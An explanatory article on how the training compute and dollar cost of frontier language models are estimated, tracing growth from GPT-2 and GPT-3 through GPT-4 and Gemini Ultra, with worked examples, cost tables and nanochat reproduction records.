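# How the computing power and cost of training frontier AI models have grown since 2019

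## How training compute is counted and priced

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer starts with random values, and a cluster of specialised chips adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a huge body of text well. This process is called training, and a training run is one instance of it, from the first adjustment to the finished model. Since 2019, the computation used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of more than 100,000, and the cost of a single run has risen from tens of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions.

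Most of the figures behind that statement are estimates, because the leading companies no longer publish the details of their models. Outsiders reconstruct the amount of computation from what a developer does disclose, then put a price on it. Two correct cost figures for the same run can differ by a factor of 30, depending on the price used.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easily confused with chip speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), usually in teraFLOP/s, or trillions per second. Older papers also use the petaflop-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

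Which operations count toward the total is partly a matter of convention. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify what to include. The total covers pre-training (the first and traditionally largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text), later fine-tuning, and the generation of any private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs the new model learned from. A small model can therefore have a low total even if its parent took a lot of compute to train.

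### Counting from the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a token takes two passes through the network. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass the chips trace the error of that prediction back through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This takes two multiply-and-add steps per parameter, one to work out the correction to the parameter itself and one to pass the error on to the layer before it, which makes 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

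training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this rule, though it is better known for its scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was introduced in a 2017 paper that used it for translation. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of such figures, estimates in its handbook *Estimation* that training that translation model took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The hypothetical run is about 145,000 times larger.

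The factor of 6 is rounded, and it covers only the arithmetic on the model's parameters. A transformer also compares each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text it can see at once. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, these comparisons add a share equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of 8,192 and a context of 8,192 tokens, that is 8 percent, small enough to ignore. At 131,072 tokens, a context length developers now use late in training, the comparisons take more compute than everything else combined. The European Commission restates the condition for ignoring the comparisons with the number of parameters in place of the width, apparently by mistake, since practically any model would then meet it.

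*Hugging Carbon*, a 2026 study of training emissions, puts the typical multiplier between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. Using the total parameter count could inflate the estimate many times over.

The rule fits reinforcement learning less well. In this later stage, the model writes answers and learns from their scores. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, and the developer may discard much of what the model writes. An estimate based only on the pre-training text leaves out all of the compute used in this stage.

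### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, but the figure depends on the software. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report tests on 128 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. During 2024, utilization in training a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 rose from 34 to 54 percent on the same hardware.

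NVIDIA's specification sheet lists a peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100 at 16-bit precision, with an asterisk. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications. Estimators normally use the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at about 989 teraFLOP/s. Using the larger figure instead doubles the resulting estimate.

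Suppose that 1,000 H100s train the invented model for 30 days at 40 percent utilization. Each chip achieves 0.4 × 989 teraFLOP/s, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the cluster achieves about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Over 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, it performs 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP, which agrees with the count from the model. The run uses 1,000 × 30 × 24 = 720,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the cluster would cost $1.44 million.

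When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model, since counting from the hardware usually requires a guess about utilization. Using both is better still, because the two counts can be checked against each other. If they matched only at 90 percent utilization, one of the inputs would almost certainly be wrong. Epoch AI has also estimated compute from cost. For Mistral Large, a French model, it used a known training cost and a cloud provider's price list, in effect reversing the last step of the invented example.

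The European Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, which makes training runs on newer chips look larger. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can record up to twice the FLOP for the same chip-hours, although each operation is less precise.

The Commission asks developers to estimate training compute to within 30 percent, which is reasonable because they have the training logs. Outside estimates are less precise. Epoch AI grades its own by their 90 percent confidence intervals: "confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A hardware-based estimate still gets the top grade if only utilization is unknown, but it usually gets the lowest if the number of chips and the length of the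 run are guesses.

### When the developer discloses nothing

For many commercial models, the inputs needed for either formula are unavailable. The usual fallback is to estimate training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or programming. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects models whose training compute is known, along with their scores on many benchmarks, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute would have produced the score of the model with undisclosed compute. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

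To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models for which it was known and estimated it from the remaining ones. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Of two Chinese models, Qwen-2 had a close estimate, at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP against a true figure of 3.0 × 10^24, while the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times the true value. The method can overestimate in this way because it cannot distinguish a model that used a lot of compute from one that used a little compute efficiently.

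The problem gets worse for models newer than those used to fit the curves. Training techniques improve every year, so the method tends to overestimate the newer models' compute. For this reason Epoch AI declined to apply it to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by computing for longer when they answer. These two exclusions cover much of what the leading companies have released since late 2024, so the factor of 2.2 describes how the method performs on older models that are easier to estimate. Using compute figures derived from benchmark scores to show that compute improves benchmark scores would also be circular, and Epoch AI marks such figures so that analysts can filter them out.

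Two studies from 2026 estimate a model's undisclosed size from what it has memorized. A model cannot work out a fact such as the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning, so it must store the fact, and storage takes parameters. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 models of known size and fitted a line from accuracy to parameter count. The median error was a factor of 1.48, though the 90 percent interval extends to about a factor of 3 in either direction. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) derives lower bounds on size from how well a model continues famous texts that nearly every developer trains on.

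Neither result is enough to calculate training compute, because the number of training tokens is still unknown. For mixture-of-experts models, Li also found that knowledge correlates more closely with the total number of parameters than with the number of active parameters, which the formula uses.

### Four prices for one run

"The cost of training" can mean at least four different sums. The table gives all four for the invented run.

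| Sum | How to work it out | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity | about $0.9 million |
| Rental cost | 720,000 chip-hours at $2 | $1.4 million |
| Price of the cluster | 1,000 chips at about $31,000 each, with servers and networking | about $31 million |
| Yearly research compute | Rental cost divided by the share of final runs in the company's research computing | $6 million to $15 million |

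Amortized cost treats the cluster as an asset the developer owns and will keep using. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assume that chips lose value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year as better ones appear, which leaves 72 percent of the value after one year. At that rate, a 30-day run on new hardware uses up about 2.6 percent of the hardware's value. For a $31 million cluster that is roughly $830,000, and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds perhaps $60,000. If the chips were already a year old, the hardware cost would fall to $600,000.

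The cost estimate depends heavily on the assumption that chips lose 28 percent of their value a year, but rental prices have not always fallen that fast. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that in early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years before.

Rental cost is easier to calculate, and it includes the provider's profit margin. Patel and Nishball put the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.42 an hour before any margin, so the hypothetical run of 720,000 chip-hours would cost about $1.0 million. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, which would raise the cost of the same run from $1.2 million to $1.7 million.

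Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were, on average, about twice as high as amortized ones, which they prefer for companies that own their hardware. They checked both methods against two models with known costs, and each method was closer for one model. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, they put the true cost of the final run at about $1.2 million. The amortized method gave a little under $1 million, and the rental method gave $2.0 million. The logbook for OPT-175B, a model that Meta released in 2022, implies a cost of $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million, and the amortized method gave $0.7 million.

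Estimating the cost of a training run from its FLOP alone requires guessing both the utilization and the price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide FLOP by the achieved speed to get chip-hours, then multiply by an hourly price. For pre-training, they assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, partly because the Chinese companies in their study used a version of the H100 with slower connections. With those ranges, the estimated cost of 10^24 FLOP runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

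Before training can start, a company must find the money for the whole cluster. Patel and Nishball give $250,000 for an eight-chip H100 server with its share of networking and storage, so 1,000 chips come to about $31 million. An earlier SemiAnalysis estimate of more than $4 billion in servers for 100,000 chips implies more than $40 million. Most headlines about billion-dollar machines refer to this upfront price. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion as of March 2025. The upfront price shows how much capital a company needs to compete, but charging it all to a single run makes sense only if the cluster is scrapped afterwards. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate a hardware price of $800 million and an amortized cost of $40 million.

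Yearly research compute is all the computing a company does in a year to develop models, including small trials, failed attempts, models it never releases, and the final training runs that produce the released ones. It excludes inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. Denain and Wu find that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent over later twelve-month periods. If the invented model were its company's only release of the year, the company's research compute would cost between $6 million and $15 million at those shares.

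Cottier and colleagues estimate a much smaller multiple, with model development using 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run in total. The two findings are compatible. The smaller multiple covers the development of one model and rests mostly on evidence from 2020 to 2022, while the larger one covers a company's whole research programme, including work that may benefit only later models or none at all. The larger multiple also compares dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

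None of the four sums includes salaries. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, research staff, including their share awards, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost.

### The logarithmic scale

Training runs since 2019 span more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute, too wide a range to read on a linear axis. If such an axis were one metre tall with 10^26 FLOP at the top, the invented run of 10^24 FLOP would stand one centimetre high, and a run of 10^21 FLOP would stand a hundredth of a millimetre high. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios instead. If the same metre runs from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, each tenfold increase takes up 20 centimetres, and the invented run sits 60 centimetres up.

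On a logarithmic axis, growth by a constant factor each year appears as a straight line, and a change of pace as a bend. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest known run month by month this way, with one unit of height for each factor of ten. But the axis makes absolute size hard to see. The step from 10^25 to 10^26 looks the same as any other tenfold step, yet it adds nine times as much computation as going from zero to 10^25.

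The slope of the line is a growth rate, which authors state as a yearly multiple, as orders of magnitude per year, or as a doubling time. The base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple is the number of orders of magnitude per year, and 3.6 divided by that number is the doubling time in months (3.6 is twelve months times the base-10 logarithm of 2). Growth of 5 times a year, close to the long-run pace of frontier training compute, is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

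| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.30 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 2.5 years |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1 year |

Differences in yearly growth compound quickly. Over six years, growth of 2.5 times a year produces a total increase of about 240-fold, while growth of 5 times a year produces an increase of more than 15,000-fold.

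Errors in compute estimates can also be converted into time, which helps in judging how much they matter. The benchmark method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, or about a third of an order of magnitude. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, frontier compute increases by that much in six months. An estimate with that error can still place a model on a trend spanning five orders of magnitude, but it cannot settle which of two models released around the same time used more compute. A "speculative" estimate, uncertain by a factor of 31 either way, could be off by two years of growth.

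## GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2020: from thousands of dollars to millions

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It had more than ten times as many parameters as the company's first GPT and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives these figures but not the hardware, training time or cost. The company withheld the data, the training code and the full model, citing the risk of misuse, and released larger versions in stages until November. All published figures for GPT-2's compute and cost are therefore outside estimates.

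Epoch AI puts GPT-2's training compute at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The parameter formula depends on the number of tokens processed in training. The 40 gigabytes of English text comes to about 10.7 billion tokens, but a developer can train on the same text many times, and OpenAI did not publish the number of passes. In notes quoted in Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Epoch AI calls 12 passes the most credible single value but uses 20, the approximate mean of the plausible range: 6 × 1.5 billion parameters × 10.7 billion tokens × 20 passes = 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has reproduced GPT-2 several times, assumes 100 billion tokens in total, or about nine passes, which gives 9 × 10^20 FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

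GPT-2 was large for a language model, but it was not the largest training run of its time. Epoch AI lists Google's 2016 translation system GNMT at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times GPT-2's total. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2019. Growth therefore looks steeper measured from GPT-2 than from the largest runs up to 2019.

### Where the $43,000 comes from

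The usual estimate of GPT-2's training cost is $43,000, based on running 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices (TPUs are Google's own AI chips) for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. The number of devices has some support, because Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card lists 256 TPU cores and each device has eight. The $8 was Google's list price. The 168 hours, or one week, are an assumption, and the training duration is undisclosed according to the same model card.

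The $43,000 estimate comes from a Reddit comment that a user copied into sharemywin's *Ask HN* thread, where the calculation ends in a question mark, "32 * 24 * 7 * 8 = $43k?" The same message quotes a tweet with a figure of $2,048 an hour, which is eight times too high because it treats all 256 cores as separate devices. Karpathy (2026) repeats the $43,000 in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, but he cites a 2019 Reddit thread and the Hugging Face card for it, so his paper is not independent evidence.

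A training time of one week is possible. At a peak of about 420 teraFLOP/s each, 32 devices could perform 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a week, so the two compute estimates would imply a utilization of 11 to 24 percent. If OpenAI had achieved the 30 to 50 percent typical of later runs, training would have taken 1.5 to 5.5 days and cost roughly $10,000 to $34,000 at list prices.

Other estimates for models of this size are higher. The makers of OpenGPT-2, an independent copy from August 2019, estimated their cloud costs at about $50,000. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), which draws on internal data from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, estimates that one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model costs $80,000. Ten runs of each of two configurations would cost $1.6 million. So even in 2019, developing such a model could cost over a million dollars, although the final run cost tens of thousands.

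Epoch AI's amortized figure for GPT-2 is $4,000, a tenth of the usual estimate. Amortized estimates are usually half of rental estimates, which does not explain a tenfold gap. Epoch AI's figures for models that Google trained on its own chips are also low for the compute used, which suggests that it values TPUs near what they cost Google. OpenAI was a customer and presumably paid more.

### GPT-3: the same formula, with better inputs

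For GPT-3, in May 2020, OpenAI published both numbers that the formula needs, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 160 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-2. Most of the increase came from the size of the model. Parameters grew 117-fold, while tokens processed grew between 1.4-fold and 3-fold, depending on how many passes GPT-2's training made through its data.

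OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted by Nvidia, that it trained GPT-3 on V100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, in a cluster that Microsoft provided. It didn't disclose the number of chips, how long training took or the price, but outsiders had much less to guess than with GPT-2.

The best-known estimate, $4.6 million, appeared within a week in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* by Chuan Li, who was chief science officer at Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li calculated that the training would take 355 years on a single V100 from the cheapest GPU cloud available. These figures imply a speed of 28 teraFLOP/s and a price of about $1.50 an hour. The price is low, but the speed is also low, at 22 percent of the V100's peak of 125 teraFLOP/s. At 35 percent utilization, the same hourly price would bring the estimate down to $3 million.

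Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that utilization and spreads the purchase price of the chips over two years of use. At $10,000 per V100, this method gives about $1.1 million for GPT-3. It leaves out servers, networking and electricity, which make up about half of the cost in Epoch AI's later work. The later estimate for GPT-3 is $2 million because it includes them.

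Voronoi's *The Training Costs of AI Models Over Time* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at $4,324,883, a figure from Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024. No outside estimate of that cost can be so precise. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay on how much further companies could afford to scale, uses $5 million for compute and adds "maybe another $10m in labour", a guess based on the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI.

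Estimates of GPT-3's compute cost range from $2 million to $5 million, mostly because some use amortized cost and others use rental cost. The increase from GPT-2 is less certain. It is a factor of about 100 when comparing the two cloud-price estimates, but 500 in Epoch AI's amortized figures, probably because Epoch AI assigns such a low value to GPT-2's TPUs.

### Why OpenAI made the jump

GPT-2 could translate, summarize and answer questions without any training for those tasks, but far less well than specialised systems. OpenAI took this as a reason to continue, writing in its 2019 announcement that it expected performance "to increase further with more compute and data". At the time, developers normally fine-tuned a language model on a large set of examples for each new task. OpenAI built GPT-3 to test whether a much larger model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt,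 without fine-tuning. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, scores rose with model size when the prompt included 32 examples.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them also at OpenAI, had found that prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, and they advised using most of any extra compute to train a larger model. GPT-3's size relative to its training data matches that advice.

By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, cost $4 million in 2019, twice as much as GPT-3. But no language model before GPT-3 on the same list cost more than about $200,000.

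Some observers were struck mainly by how little GPT-3 had cost. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, called it expensive by the conventions of deep learning but cheap by the standards of scientific, commercial or military budgets. *Are we in an AI overhang?* compared its cost with the research and capital spending of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which together came to very roughly $100 billion a year. It judged a training run 100 times larger, costing $1 billion or more, "entirely plausible right now". Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, thought a company might spend $1 billion on training a single language model within five years. *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*, which reported this prediction, treated spending on that scale as a problem and called the economics "incredibly prohibitive".

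### What a GPT-2-level model costs now

The cost of matching GPT-2's performance fell sharply even as the largest training runs became more expensive. Karpathy's public reproductions are the best record of this decline because he publishes the code, the hardware used and the training hours.

In May 2024 Karpathy started with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Training it took an hour and a half on eight A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). Two months later he used the same program, llm.c, to train the full-size model on eight H100s in 24 hours for $672, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). His next project, nanochat, only has to match GPT-2's performance, not copy its design. The first version of *nanochat*, from 2025, took about 12 hours and cost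 about $300 to reach that performance.

| Date | Run | Hardware | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 devices | 168 (assumed) | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100s | 24 | $672 |
| 2025 | nanochat, first version | 8 H100s | about 12 | about $300 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 3.04 | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 2.02 | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 1.80 | $43 |
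| 14 March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100s | 1.65 | $40 |

The costs for 2026 assume $24 an hour for the eight chips. According to *nanochat*'s introductory page, the two-hour run would cost about $15 on spare cloud capacity, which the provider can take back at any time. The 1.65-hour record was still the latest entry when RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, listed it in June 2026. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* gives the record run's cost as $48, but that is the price of the two-hour run. The record run costs about $40, so the cost has fallen about 1,100-fold since 2019, if the $43,000 figure is right.

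To count as "GPT-2 level", a nanochat run must beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks. nanochat's *Leaderboard* reports that Karpathy repeated the two-hour run seven times and got scores between 0.251 and 0.268. Three of the seven fell short of GPT-2, although the average was just above it. The next record beat GPT-2 by more, averaging 0.269 over five runs. None of the prices includes Karpathy's experiments or the work Hugging Face and Nvidia put into preparing the training text.

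### Cheaper computation and better methods

The $73 run of January 2026 is the easiest to take apart, because its log gives the total number of operations, 4.33 × 10^19. The cost fell 590-fold from GPT-2, and that fall is the product of three factors. Their sizes depend on which compute estimate for GPT-2 is right:

| Source of the saving | If GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | If GPT-2 took 9 × 10^20 FLOP |
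|---|---|---|
| Fewer operations | 44 times | 21 times |
| More peak speed per dollar | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| Higher utilization | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |

The middle row compares a TPU v3 device at $8 an hour with an H100 at $3. The last row compares nanochat's 50 percent utilization with the 11 to 24 percent implied by the assumption that GPT-2 trained for a week. On a logarithmic scale, the reduction in operations accounts for roughly 50 to 60 percent of the fall in cost. If OpenAI needed less than a week, the gain in utilization and the total fall would both be smaller. At 50 percent utilization and the higher compute estimate, GPT-2 would have cost about $20,000 to train, and the fall to $73 would be about 280-fold.

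Most of the saved operations came from training on less text. The January run processed 8.8 billion tokens, compared with 100 to 213 billion for GPT-2, and used a little over half as many operations per token. Part of the reason is that Karpathy used better text, FineWeb-Edu, which consists of web pages that Hugging Face filtered for educational value. He also credits a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes) and changes to the model's design. Gundlach suspects that much of the apparent progress in data is really progress in how it is used, since OpenAI could have saved a lot of compute in 2019 by collecting more text and training on it only once.

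Gundlach also split the earlier fall in cost, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024, into a tenfold gain from hardware, a threefold gain from fewer operations and a remaining factor of about 2.25. The hardware figure uses the H100's peak speed with sparsity, which is double its normal peak speed. At the normal peak speed, the hardware gain is about 5.5-fold, and the remaining factor, mostly better utilization, doubles to 4.5.

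The records after January 2026 used the same chips at the same assumed price, so none of the savings came from cheaper hardware. Switching most of the arithmetic to 8-bit numbers cut the training time by 4 percent. Using larger batches, so that the model processed more text before each adjustment of its parameters, saved another 5 percent. The biggest step, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came mainly from replacing the FineWeb-Edu dataset with Nvidia's ClimbMix. An AI agent, experimenting on a smaller model without human direction, then found the improvements that cut the time to 1.80 hours.

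It is uncertain how much of these savings would carry over to large models. Keller Jordan, who founded a similar contest for a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, has said that some of its winning tricks are unlikely to scale. The savings from cheaper computation do carry over, at least in part. At the January run's cost per operation, repeating GPT-3's training exactly as OpenAI did it would cost about $530,000, roughly a ninth of Li's 2020 estimate, if a large cluster could match the utilization of eight chips.

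## GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, 2022 to 2023: runs near a hundred million dollars

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count and number of training tokens, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits both, along with the hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

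OpenAI did disclose that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final prediction error shortly after the main training run began. It used a scaling law fitted to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If outside estimates of GPT-4's compute are right, the largest of these models took about as much compute as GPT-2. Such a forecast presumably made an expensive run easier to approve. The chart of the result shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot work out the FLOP from it.

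### From reported chips to a FLOP count

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from counting the hardware. Its database listing, *Compute-intensive models*, gives 25,000 A100s. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives the duration as 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s, so in 95 days the cluster could have performed at most

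25,000 × 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Depending on how long training lasted, Epoch AI's compute figure implies that the chips ran at 31 to 35 percent of their peak throughput, near the bottom of the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. At 50 percent, the total would be about 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

The chip count and the duration come from secondhand reports that OpenAI has not confirmed. The best-known collection of leaked details is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a subscriber article that drew on unnamed sources.

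Other leaked numbers allow a rough check of the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP figure. Fortune (2024) cites reports of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, and Epoch AI's listing mentions an unverified total of 13 trillion training tokens. If every parameter were used for every token, even a 1-trillion-parameter model would have needed 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 25,000 A100s could perform in 100 days at full speed. But Patel and Wong describe GPT-4 as a sparse model, or mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 270 billion active parameters, which is plausible for a sparse model of that size. The leaks are therefore consistent with one another, though they may share the same sources.

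Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, within a factor of two to three of the central estimate. But Epoch also grades the estimate "speculative", which allows for an error of a factor of 31. The narrower interval probably assumes that the reports about the cluster are roughly right. GPT-4 would have used 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 by the central estimate, and 26 times as much even at the lower end of the interval.

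### Gemini Ultra: a chip type but no chip count

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in December 2023. Its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes the hardware as "a large fleet" of TPU v4 chips in several data centres. Google groups these chips in "SuperPods" of 4,096, but the report does not give the number of SuperPods, the length of the training run or the size of the model. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told DCD, a data-centre trade publication, that Google had used several sites partly because of limits on space and power, but he would not say how many sites.

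The report gives more detail about reliability. With so many chips, some were always failing, and Google expected faulty hardware to silently corrupt a calculation every week or two. Earlier large runs had saved their progress to storage at intervals and restarted from there after a failure. For Gemini, Google kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory, which made recovery much faster. The share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps rose from 85 to 97 percent, which meant 14 percent more training from the same chip-hours. This share is different from utilization, because a chip can do useful work at well under its peak speed.

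Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The length of the run was not reported, so Epoch combined the model's benchmark scores with what it calls "guesstimates" about the hardware. Its entry lists 57,000 chips, or about 14 SuperPods. At 40 percent of a peak speed of 275 teraFLOP/s each, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP a month, so the estimate corresponds to a run of about three months. A six-month run would take nearly 10^26 FLOP.

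The benchmark half of the estimate also has problems. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4 percent for GPT-4. But Google used a procedure in which the model writes out its reasoning many times and takes the consensus answer if enough attempts agree, while OpenAI gave GPT-4 five worked examples. An analyst who compared the two scores directly would attribute to Gemini Ultra's training some of the gain from the extra compute Google used during the exam.

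SemiAnalysis predicted in 2023 that Google would reach five times GPT-4's pre-training compute by the end of the year. Epoch AI's central estimate of training compute is 2.4 times as high for Gemini Ultra as for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra was probably the larger run, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the ratio could easily be 1 or 5.

### Pricing the two runs

The most detailed cost estimates for both models come from *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The study covers up to 45 models (41 in a later version), each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. It estimates their amortized cost and, mainly as a check, their rental cost at the price for a three-year commitment. Both methods show costs growing by a factor of between two and three each year. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the study also estimates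 the full cost of development, including experiments and research staff.

GPT-4 shows how the amortized method works. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, giving about $31,000 per chip. At that price, 25,000 chips cost about $770 million, close to their published estimate of $800 million for the cluster.

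A100s had been available for about 21 months by May 2022, when training probably began. At the study's rate of depreciation, they had lost 43 percent of their value and were worth about $17,500 per chip. A 95-day run used up a further 8 percent of that, or about $1,500 per chip. This comes to $37 million across the cluster. Electricity adds about $3 million, bringing the total to the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues give for GPT-4.

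Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although it used more than twice as much compute. The figure is lower because of how they valued the chips. Google does not sell TPUs, so they made a low estimate of $2,200 for a TPU v4, based on manufacturing costs, and a high estimate of $12,100, based on the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. They used the geometric mean, about $5,200. With the high estimate, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $67 million, more than GPT-4.

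The cost estimates for both models have wide error ranges. For models trained on Nvidia chips, the true amortized cost could be between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. For models trained on TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times, or $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. Because the two ranges overlap, outsiders can't tell from these figures which run cost more.

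### Six prices for GPT-4

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the only insider to have publicly given a figure for the cost of training GPT-4. Asked at an MIT event whether it had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more than that and, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, did not elaborate.

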